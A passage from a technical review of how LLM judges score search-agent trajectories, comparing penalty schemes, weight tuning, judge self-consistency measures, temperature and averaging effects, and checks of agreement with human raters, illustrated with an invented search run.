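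Version B might plausibly score 1 for target, 0.75 for evidence (three of four facts), 0.75 for progress (three of four useful searches), 1 for tool use and 0.5 for communication, which covers whether the reasoning stays tied to the evidence. The general weights give an overall score of 0.81, and the weights in the other three rows give between 0.80 and 0.83.

The question type matters so little because the rows of weights are so similar. Switching rows shifts at most 0.10 of the total weight, so it can't change a score by more than 0.10. Misclassifying a question therefore does little damage, but varying the weights by question type can't help much either. Chen and colleagues tested several replacements for the human search record that guides their judge, but they don't report a comparison with equal weights.

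### Six scores for one run

The table lists the scores for the invented run. The last column is for the case where the model knew the county from memory and the judge recognised this.

| Scheme | Full marks | Version A | Version B | Version B, county from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions, each fault once | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Gravest error | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Six equal yes/no checks | 1 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
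| Five criteria scored 0 to 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| HaPRL's general weights | 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Positive and negative criteria | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

HaPRL's figure for version A uses an assumed tool-use score of 0.75, because one query in four is vague. Scores aren't comparable across rows, because 0.5 means different things on different scales, so the differences within a row are more informative. The use of memory changes the score only on the gravest-error scale. That scale doesn't penalize the vague query, which loses the most points under deductions. A developer should decide which of these differences matters before choosing a scheme.

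### Penalties set by judgment or trial

Most designers seem to choose penalty sizes by judgment. Chen and colleagues explain why some question types need more weight on evidence, but not why that weight should be 0.40 instead of 0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch use ResearcherBench, a test of deep-research systems for which experienced AI researchers wrote the criteria and weighted them from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). Such weights are easy to explain and dispute, which is an advantage when nobody has data for fitting them.

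Da Costa and Souza Filho chose their five values through experiments with the base model, but they don't describe the alternatives they tried or how they compared them. The values may suit that model better than a trained one. If a base model often misreads results but an improved agent rarely does, the difference between 0.4 and 0.7 will separate many runs early in training and few later.

For training, the ratios between penalties can matter more than their absolute sizes. Both of these methods use a procedure that compares several runs on the same question and rewards each according to its distance from the group's average:

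$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. If three runs score 1, 0.7 and 0.4, halving the penalties makes them 1, 0.85 and 0.7, and all three values of $A_i$ stay the same. The absolute size starts to matter when scores hit a floor, or when the process score is added to a separate reward for the answer.

Translation researchers have weighted errors by severity for longer. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), human raters mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large 2021 study of machine translation by Freitag and colleagues, used MQM with weights of 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage that was not a translation at all. Raters marked at most five errors per segment,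 which limited the total penalty for long segments.

Freitag and colleagues chose those weights partly by testing them. They fixed a minor error at 1 point, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one, and looked for weights that kept the ranking of translation systems stable when they resampled the test set. Search researchers could do the same with agents. If the repeated search in the Levi Casey run counts as minor and the missing county as major, version B has 6 penalty points and version A, with its vague query, has 7. The missing county then accounts for most of both scores, as it arguably should. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, so this test can rule out weights that make the ranking unstable but can't show that the remaining ones are right.

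### Weights tuned on a benchmark

Xiong and colleagues combine three scores in *F2DR*:

$$S = 0.75\,C + T + 1.25\,A$$

$C$ measures whether the retrieved material covers the expected facts, $T$ is the trajectory score and $A$ grades the final answer. To choose the weights, they tried all six ways of assigning 0.75, 1 and 1.25 to the three parts, plus equal weights. They measured how often the judge scored the preferred run higher across 1,070 pairs.

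| Judge | Equal weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.52% | 85.79% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 73.75% | 74.95% |
| GPT-5 | 68.93% | 69.25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68.47% | 68.87% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 71.03% | 70.56% |

With the chosen weights instead of equal ones, DeepSeek-R1 gained the equivalent of about 24 pairs and GPT-5 about three, while Doubao did slightly worse. Xiong and colleagues chose the weights on the same pairs they used for their main results, so these gains are probably a little too high. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three models whose majority vote first decided which run in each pair was better. Human reviewers then checked the pairs, but DeepSeek-R1's high score may still partly reflect agreement with its own earlier judgments.

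Including the trajectory score $T$ matters more than the choice of weights. Removing $T$ lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 78.41%, while the worst of the seven weightings reached 81.96%. These results don't help set the penalty for a repeated search, because the tuned weights apply to the three parts and not to the six checks inside $T$. The experiment measured agreement with preferences and didn't test whether agents trained with these weights search better.

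### Penalties fitted to human scores

If people have already graded some runs, a designer can estimate the weights that best reproduce their scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for a set of 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions. The data recorded which yes/no criteria each answer met and its total score, but not what each criterion was worth. Least-squares regression recovered the weights by minimising

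$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_k w_k v_{ik}\Big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the total score of answer $i$ and $v_{ik}$ shows whether it met criterion $k$. The weights came out close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. The graders were evidently adding up fixed points. The same regression on human-graded search runs would show whether people judge searches that way, or whether one bad error changes how they view everything else.

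RULERS, the system of Hong and colleagues, allows for the second possibility. Its judge marks each checklist item 0, 1 or 2 for absent, partly present or clearly present. It averages these into a score $s_k$ for each trait, such as organisation or language. A regression on 200 human-graded texts then predicts the human score from the traits, their squares and their products, along with some signals of uncertainty. Leaving out those signals and the squares, it has the form

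$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k s_k + \sum_{k<l} \beta_{kl}\, s_k s_l$$

The product terms let the penalty for one fault depend on whether another is present. In a search rubric, the fitted terms could make the penalty for a missing search and early stopping together smaller than the sum of their separate penalties, because they're usually the same mistake. A final step converts $z$ to the human scale by matching ranks, so a text at the 80th percentile of the fitted values gets the score at the 80th percentile of the human grades.

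To see how much the fitting contributed, Hong and colleagues applied the same adjustment to a judge that gives one overall score. All results below use GPT-4o-mini and report agreement with humans as weighted kappa.

| Texts | One score | One score, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
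| Text written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the argumentative essays, the adjustment alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. On the summaries, the result depended on the amount of data. With only 100 graded examples, the adjusted single score reached 0.37, compared with 0.34 for RULERS. More complicated fitting needs more human grades, and a long search run takes far longer to grade than a summary.

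None of these texts is a search trajectory. In training, the mapping would also be fitted to the runs available at the start, and the agent would then change. Hong and colleagues note that the mapping may need refitting if the score distribution differs substantially.

### Too lenient, then too strict

The recalibration of the rubric in *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to adjust severity by hand. An LLM judge graded legal arguments based on Chinese court cases, scoring three dimensions from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the average to a 100-point scale. They went through three versions of the rubric and compared each with one lawyer's scores on the same 200 answers.

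| Rubric | Average over all graded answers | Scores of 3 or 4 | Average on the 200 answers | Lawyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checklist | 77.3 | 79.8% | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict version | 58.0 | 40.0% | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Final version | 73.0 | 70.2% | 71.3 | 75.5 |

The first checklist scored strong models near the top of the scale, which made them hard to tell apart. The strict version fixed that but penalised ordinary omissions too heavily. The final version keeps strict caps for answers that are unreadable, don't respond to the question or argue for the wrong side, and otherwise gives partial credit for usable analysis.

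The first checklist came closest to the lawyer's average, at 1.3 points too high, while the final version was 4.2 points too low. But an average can match by accident if the judge scores some answers too high and others too low. After the recalibration, the correlation between the judge's scores and the combined scores of two lawyers on individual answers was only 0.31. Changing the severity moved the average, but the judge's ranking of answers still often differed from the lawyers'. Someone tuning a search rubric should therefore compare scores run by run.

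### Direct tests of scoring formats

None of these studies scores the same search runs once by deductions and once by points earned, and none compares a three-level scale with a five-level or ten-level one on search runs. So the case for any search rubric format still rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

Xiong and colleagues ran the closest test on search runs. They compared *F2DR* with a prompt that asks the judge to invent its own criteria and give the whole run one score between 0 and 1. All 16 judge models favored the preferred run more often with *F2DR*, by 9.2 percentage points on average. But *F2DR* also gave the judge a list of expected facts, which the simple prompt didn't, so the gain can't be attributed to the scoring format alone.

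Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 chatbot conversations written and labelled by a language model. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness. On the graded criteria, it was within one level of the reference label in 85% to 93% of cases. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness, so the higher match rate may not be due to the shorter scale.

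The cancer-care study by Zhang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. The LLM judge and the doctors agreed on 85% and 91% of items for the two dimensions with two possible outcomes, and on 69% to 78% for the three dimensions with up to four. Some of the difference arises because raters who guess match more often when there are only two options. The doctors also agreed with one another on only 69% to 78% of items in those three dimensions, so human experts find them difficult to score too.

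## Whether the judge gives the same score twice

Version B of the invented Levi Casey run can score 1, 2 or 3 under AI-SearchPlanner's rubric, because the prompt doesn't specify how to deduct points for a fault that matches two lines. The same judge might deduct different amounts each time it grades the run. Two identical searches would then earn different rewards in training, and a developer could mistake a lucky score for a better agent. Self-consistency is the extent to which a judge gives the same score when it grades the same trajectory again.

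### What can change between two gradings

A language model picks each token from a probability distribution, and its temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 chatbot answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge's average scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures, so raising the temperature mostly made individual scores less reliable.

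Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, as *MARO* (2026) notes, citing earlier work. Providers process many requests together, and tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which token has the highest probability.

Rewording the prompt can also change the scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had a panel of models score school essays before and after paraphrasing the rubric. The order of the judges from harshest to most lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed a lot in English (0.56). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which covers rubrics for deep-research and coding agents, reports that weaker judges are especially sensitive to wording.

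The order of the criteria could also matter, since a harsh verdict on the first may affect the second. The closest evidence is about the order of two answers in a comparison. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 1,120 pairs of answers to three small models in both orders. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% of pairs. Some of those inconsistencies were probably random, because a judge can also give a different verdict when the order stays the same.

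When a rubric doesn't say how to round scores, such as those that fall in the gaps between AI-SearchPlanner's score bands, the score can vary even if the judge finds the same faults. A provider can also change the judge by replacing the model behind a name.

### Measures of agreement

The exact repeat rate is the share of trajectories that get an identical score both times. It's easy to understand, but it overstates the consistency of a judge that uses few scores. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Two raters who each assigned that label at random to 95% of items would agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

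Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two gradings were unrelated but used each score as often as they actually did. Plain kappa treats a change from 3 to 4 as seriously as a change from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, usually by squaring them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed mean squared difference}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

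Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same trajectory, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of gradings, even when some scores are missing, and researchers can choose how to measure disagreement. They commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 as good.

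The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between trajectories:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

$\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between trajectories' average scores over many gradings, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeat gradings of one trajectory.

The table applies these measures to two invented judges, each of which grades ten trajectories twice. Alpha uses squared differences.

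| | Judge that uses the full scale | Judge that nearly always says 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First grading | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 4 |
| Second grading | 1 1 2 3 3 3 4 4 5 4 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 4 3 |
| Exact repeat rate | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| Alpha | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| ICC | 0.95 | −0.06 |

Both judges repeat eight scores out of ten, and no score changes by more than a point. But the second judge gives its rare 4s to different trajectories each time, so its scores don't indicate which searches were better.

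A coarse scale can hide instability in another way. Version A of the Levi Casey run loses 5 or 7 points depending on how the judge counts, but scores 1 either way. A judge could find different faults each time it grades a run and still have a perfect repeat rate. Scores near the top of a scale can also hide instability. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which tests skills that agents write for themselves, two rounds of safety scores differed by only 0.10 on average, but their rank correlation was 0.61, lower than the 0.76 for scores of whether the skills could be carried out.

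Chance-corrected measures can also make a judge look worse than it is. If all the trajectories are about equally good, $\sigma_T^2$ is close to zero and even a little noise gives a low ICC. It therefore helps to also report the typical change in points.

### Repeat tests on agent trajectories

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to a multi-round search rubric. The test used 59 trajectories from Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, in which a manager agent delegates work to a search agent. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each trajectory five times on six criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

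| Criterion | What it checks | Alpha | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | Redundant or wasteful steps | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Tool selection | The right tool for each subtask | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Tool calling | Valid calls, and correct reading of the results | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Plan adherence | Actions that follow the plan | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Logical consistency | Steps grounded in earlier context | 0.73 | 0.08 |
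| Plan quality | A good plan for the goal | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The paper gives an average alpha of 0.77, though the six values in its table average 0.82. Either figure is respectable. The judge's scores were steadiest for concrete faults such as redundant calls, and least steady when scoring required coming up with a better plan. If this carries over to search rubrics, deductions for repetition should be steadier than deductions for poor strategy. On 17 trajectories from a data-analysis agent, graded ten times each, alpha was again higher for efficiency (0.81) than for logical consistency (0.66).

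Efficiency was also the criterion on which the judge matched human graders least. With scores grouped into three levels, they agreed on only 35.6% of the 59 trajectories. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge sometimes marked trajectories down for errors unrelated to efficiency, and it apparently did so very consistently when it scored the same trajectory again.

Other studies repeat the grading but report only averages over many tasks. *MiroEval* had its judge grade four deep-research systems three times on 30 tasks. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and their ranking never changed. Factuality scores varied more (73.7, 70.0 and 72.7 for one system), probably because the judge searches the web to check claims. An average over 30 tasks varies much less than the score on a single task. If the noise is independent from task to task, a standard deviation of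 0.6 points in the average implies about 3.3 points on a single task.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, compares the judge's noise with the agent's. When the judge graded the same trajectories three times, the success rates of two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Running agents afresh three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The judge therefore seems to add about as much noise as the agents do, although three repeats give only a rough estimate of either.

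### Repeat tests on plain text

The larger studies of self-consistency use short texts, which are easier to read than a long search log. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each at temperature 0.6. The models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source and, in a separate task, which of two MT-Bench chatbot conversations was better, with ties allowed. The accuracy columns are for the summary task and give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

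| Judge | Alpha: summaries | Alpha: chatbots | Accuracy: one call | Accuracy: vote of three | Accuracy: no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, their consistency again varied by criterion and was much lower for fluency than for coherence.

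Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found far higher consistency on MT-Bench. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They repeated the gradings three to five times for 17 of the judges on two benchmarks, at temperature 0. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.95 on MT-Bench, where Haldar and Hockenmaier had measured 0.27 for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B. The studies used different prompts and selections of items, but the difference in temperature probably explains much of the gap.

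A judge could be highly repeatable and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, had an alpha of 0.99 on MT-Bench but reversed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers swapped places. On JudgeBench it reversed its verdict on 37% of pairs, and its kappa with the correct labels was 0.29.

Norman and colleagues also found that the judges' raw agreement with humans on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't account for all of it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, which would explain part of the gap.

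Sunkavalli's essay audit separates the judge's noise from its other errors. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times per essay, at temperature 0.7. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The total variation in scores divides as follows.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
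| Some judges are harsher than others | 16.7% |
| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge changes its score | 7.8% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Some judges are harsher on particular topics | 1.0% |

Variation between repeat scores was a fairly small part of the problem. The choice of judge mattered about twice as much, as did persistent disagreements over particular essays. These studies include no comparable breakdown for search trajectories, where the proportions may differ.

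### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the noise at no extra cost. In Sunkavalli's tests, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance in a judge's repeated scores, depending on the model. It barely affected how harshly the judges scored, since each judge's average at temperature 0 was within 9 points of its average at 0.7.

Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off sampling lowers accuracy. Their table supports this only weakly, because accuracy falls just 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of a single ordinary call, no more than the usual variation between calls. The clearer drawback is losing the gain from a vote across several calls, since a vote helps only when the calls can differ.

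Temperature 0 can also hide an ambiguous rubric. A judge that deducts twice for the missing county in 51% of sampled gradings might do so every time at temperature 0. Version B would then always score 1, and nobody would see how close the judge was to giving it a 3. Running a few gradings at a higher temperature is a quick way to find ambiguous rubric lines before fixing the temperature.

### Averaging and voting

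If the errors in $k$ gradings are independent and each has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Suppose a judge gives version B a 1 half the time and a 3 half the time. A single score has a standard deviation of 1, an average of four has 0.5, and an average of 16 has 0.25. The ICC of an average rises accordingly:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

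*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports this effect for written solutions to a spacecraft-routing problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 of the solutions five times each. The ICC was 0.75 for a single grading and 0.94 for the average of five, as the formula predicts.

But the Levi Casey average settles at 2, which blends two readings of the rubric. Although more calls make that average more precise, the developer still has to rewrite the rubric to specify whether the missing county should count once or twice.

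A majority vote suits pass/fail criteria and labels, and SRR-Judge takes one over five runs. Each extra vote helps only a little when the judge is nearly undecided. If it gives the more common verdict 60% of the time, a vote of three returns that verdict 65% of the time, and a vote of five returns it 68% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each question 50 times and found that the gains flattened after about 20 calls. Few developers would pay for 20 calls on each long trajectory. The OSWorld-Pro team spent $250 on judging its 305 tasks once, so grading each task five times would cost about $1,250.

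### A harsh judge stays harsh

Suppose a judge scores $b$ points too high or too low on average. The expected squared error of the average of $k$ gradings is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Averaging more gradings reduces only the second term, which comes from the repeat variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge in Sunkavalli's panel, scored the Brazilian essays 189 points below the human reference on average. The panel's repeat variance was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. These figures give a typical error of 194 points for one call, 190 for the average of five and 189 for the average of a hundred. The judge's actual error with three calls was larger, at 243 points, because it also disagreed with the reference about particular essays.

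Llama 3.3 70B scored the same essays 30 points higher than the human scores, so the two judges were 219 points apart. Their correlations with the human scores were still nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.53, because correlation ignores a constant difference. The human scores came from public essay-correction websites and contain errors, but those errors don't affect the gap between the models.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the opposite bias in two small models that run on local computers. Each model graded the same 300 short answers three times on a 100-point scale, and nine people also graded them. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times on 97.3% of answers, but its scores were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5 7B gave identical scores on 92.3% and was 9.5 points too high. Their correlations with the human average were only 0.28 and 0.34,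 so both would still be poor judges after subtracting the bias. Llama's repeated scores had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, while its average error was 27.7 points, so averaging the repeats would barely reduce the error.

If a judge is consistently too harsh, its scores can be adjusted by comparing them with human scores on a sample. Subtracting each judge's average bias, estimated from 100 human-graded essays, lowered the typical error across Sunkavalli's panel from 191 points to 160. Estimating the bias from only ten essays lowered it to 167. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which neither averaging nor a constant correction can fix.

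The effect of the harshness depends on how the developer uses the score. If training compares each run's score with its group's average, a judge that takes an extra point off every run changes nothing unless some runs reach the minimum score. The harshness matters more with a fixed cutoff. If developers keep only runs that score 4 or more, the same judge would cause them to discard every run that should have scored 4.

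### Fixed versions and itemised output

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay score shifted in all of them. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points, and the smallest lowered them by 19. A developer who upgraded the judge halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the agent.

Naming an exact model version prevents some of this, but providers retire versions. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through Sunkavalli's study. Regrading the same small set of trajectories on a schedule is a useful safeguard. In the essay study, regrading 20 fixed essays would usually have caught four of the five shifts, but catching the 19-point shift would have taken about 100.

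If the judge lists each deduction and code computes the total, the score no longer varies because of the judge's adding and rounding. A developer can also compare repeat gradings line by line to see which deductions appear in some but not others. Asking about each criterion in a separate call may also help. In Sunkavalli's test, this roughly halved the influence of one criterion's score on the others.

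Clearer criteria can make verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric before comparing answers, which cut contradictions between the two answer orders by 16.1%. For agent trajectories, a later version of *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports that automated prompt optimisation can make the judges more consistent. Some models may need training instead, as da Costa and Souza Filho found with their unstable base judge.

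### Spending repeat calls where scores vary

Grading every trajectory equally often wastes calls on the easy ones. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a budget of $B$ calls in proportion to each item's score variance:

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

For example, 40 judge calls might be divided among five trajectories, one with a score variance of 1 and four with a variance of 0.25 each. An equal split gives each trajectory eight calls and leaves the noisy one with a standard error of 0.35. The formula gives the noisy one 20 calls and the others five each, so all five have a standard error of 0.22. An equal split would need 100 calls to bring the noisy one down to 0.22.

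The variances aren't known in advance, so Saha and colleagues first grade every item a few times. They then use each further call on the item whose average score is least certain, allowing for the chance that the first few calls underestimated its variance. On two sets of plain-text answers, this method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst error.

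The method aims to limit the largest error on any one item, which suits a developer who is choosing individual trajectories for training. Someone who only wants an agent's average score would do better to divide the calls in proportion to the standard deviation, which spreads them more evenly. Neither rule helps with a trajectory that the judge misreads the same way every time. Its scores don't vary, so it gets the fewest extra calls.

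## Agreement with human raters and with planted faults

A judge can give version B of the Levi Casey run the same wrong score every time. Researchers test whether a judge is right by comparing its scores with those of people who have read the same runs, or by planting faults in a run and checking whether the judge detects them. Several published checks on search agents report figures above 90%, but most of them cover few runs or leave out steps that a sound check needs.

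### How to run a sound check

The sample should contain right and wrong answers, short and long runs, and several agents. It also needs runs both with and without deductions, because a random sample will contain few examples of a rare fault. The results from each group then have to be weighted by the group's real size. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 runs and deducts points for repetition in 100. People check 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 900. In the first group they agree with 40 of the deductions, and in the second they find 2 runs with repetition that the judge missed. Scaled to the full groups, the judge caught about 80 runs with repetition and missed about 36, so it found 69% of them. Without the scaling, it would seem to have found 40 out of 42, or 95%.

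Tests of judges need particular care with run length. In *AJ-Bench*, a test discussed below, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that successful desktop runs usually have fewer steps than failed ones. They included long successes and short failures because a judge could otherwise do well by favouring short runs.

Two people then rate each run separately, using the judge's rubric and the same text the judge reads. They shouldn't see the judge's scores, each other's scores or the agent's name. If the judge doesn't get the reference answer, the raters shouldn't either. A rater who knows that "Richland County" is right may overlook the missing county search, and one who reads the judge's explanation first may accept a plausible reason they would never have thought of themselves.

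The agreement between the two people is the standard for the judge. If they disagree about stopping in a fifth of runs, a judge that disagrees with each of them that often is doing about as well as a person. Low human agreement can also mean that the rubric is ambiguous. Under AI-SearchPlanner's rubric, one careful person could take 1 point off version B for the missing county and another could take off 2, and a better judge model wouldn't settle which is right.

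The results should cover each criterion separately, because a judge's total can match a person's by accident. For example, a person might deduct 1 point from version B for the repeat and 1 for stopping early, while a judge might miss both faults and deduct 2 for a strategy that "jumps about". Both would give the run 3 out of 5. For each criterion, the useful figures are recall (the share of real faults that the judge deducts for) and precision (the share of its deductions that are correct), reported separately for successful and failed runs.

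Researchers usually revise the rubric after reading the disagreements, but they then need to test the revised version on new runs, because the old runs show only that the new wording fits the cases that prompted it. The new runs should also use different questions, since two runs on the same question often retrieve the same passages.

These measurements take many runs. If a judge finds 80% of 50 real faults, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points, and it is wider if several faults come from the same run.

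### What 90% agreement can mean

Percentage agreement depends on how common the fault is. The table shows two invented samples of 100 rounds each. In each sample, a judge and a person agree on 90 rounds.

| | Half the rounds faulty | One round in ten faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the judge passes it | 45 | 85 |
| Sound, but the judge deducts | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty, and the judge deducts | 45 | 5 |
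| Faulty, but the judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Recall and precision for faults | 90% | 50% |

In the second sample, the judge misses half the faults and half its deductions are wrong. A judge that never deducted anything would also agree with the human rater 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of faulty rounds.

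### Small checks of rounds and claims

Two methods for training search agents include a human check of the judge. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes CW-GRPO, whose judge gives each round two yes/no labels. The retrieval label is 1 if the round found new, relevant information. The reasoning label is 1 if the agent's thinking follows from what it had retrieved and its query aims at something useful that is still missing. In successful runs, a search round earns training credit only if both labels are 1. Round 3 of the invented Levi Casey run should get 0 on both.

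A human annotator labelled 97 rounds, and the judge agreed on 93 (about 96%). The annotator found 58 rounds good on both counts and 39 not, so the base rate doesn't explain the high agreement. If the 93 refers to the combined label, kappa is about 0.91. Agreement was lower where the annotator was less sure, with the judge matching 87 of the 89 confident labels and 6 of the other 8.

This result is good, but the test is weak. Each round has only one human label, so we can't compare the judge's agreement with agreement between human raters. Wang and colleagues also refined the rubric during this calibration and mention no second set of rounds, so the figure may partly reflect how well they fitted the rubric's wording to these 97 rounds.

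All 97 rounds came from successful runs. This fits the method, which weights all search rounds in a failed run equally. Wang and colleagues argue that faults in failed runs are hard to attribute to a single round. A search may find nothing because of a problem with the index, and a search that looks redundant may be an attempt to verify doubtful evidence. But a rubric meant for diagnosis is needed mostly for failed runs, which this check doesn't cover.

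In training, the judge withheld credit from 13.84% of the rounds in successful runs, whereas the annotator had faulted 40% of the calibration rounds. Run length may explain the gap. The annotator faulted 3 of the 20 calibration rounds from two-round runs, compared with 24 of the 42 from runs of four rounds or more. If most training runs were short, a person would have faulted about 14% of the rounds too; otherwise, the judge was too lenient. Relabelling a few dozen rounds from the training runs would have settled the question.

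*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a narrower task. It builds training questions from known facts, so each question comes with a list of claims that a search should establish. For the Levi Casey question, the list might include "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina" and "Forest Acres is in Richland County". The judge reads numbered extracts from what the run retrieved and finds the earliest one that explicitly states each claim. The agent gets credit for a claim only at that extract, not when it finds the claim again.

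Annotators checked 10 randomly chosen runs containing 67 claims. The judge was right 91.0% of the time about whether a claim had support, and 94.0% of the time about which extract first supported it. The second judgment seems harder, so its higher score probably covers only the claims that had support.

Random sampling helps here because it doesn't limit the check to successful runs. But the 91% agreement would have an uncertainty range of about 82% to 96% even if the 67 claims were independent, and they aren't, because they come from only ten runs. Luo and colleagues report neither how often the annotators agreed with each other nor how many of the 67 claims had support. In a separate sample of their training runs, the median run had support for 42% of its claims when the answer was right and 26% when it was wrong. If the 67 claims had support at similar rates, 91% agreement would mean a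 kappa of roughly 0.8.

That result is encouraging for this one task. But finding a stated fact in a passage is much easier than deciding whether an agent should have searched again, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably a judge can apply the rest of a search rubric.

### Raters who had seen the model's reasons

The figures for *F2DR* are higher still, but they measure how far the annotators agreed with one another. Xiong and colleagues report this "human consistency" for each of their six search criteria, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The values range from 0.91 for atomicity to 0.97 for intent understanding. Iteration innovation, the criterion closest to repetition, gets 0.96.

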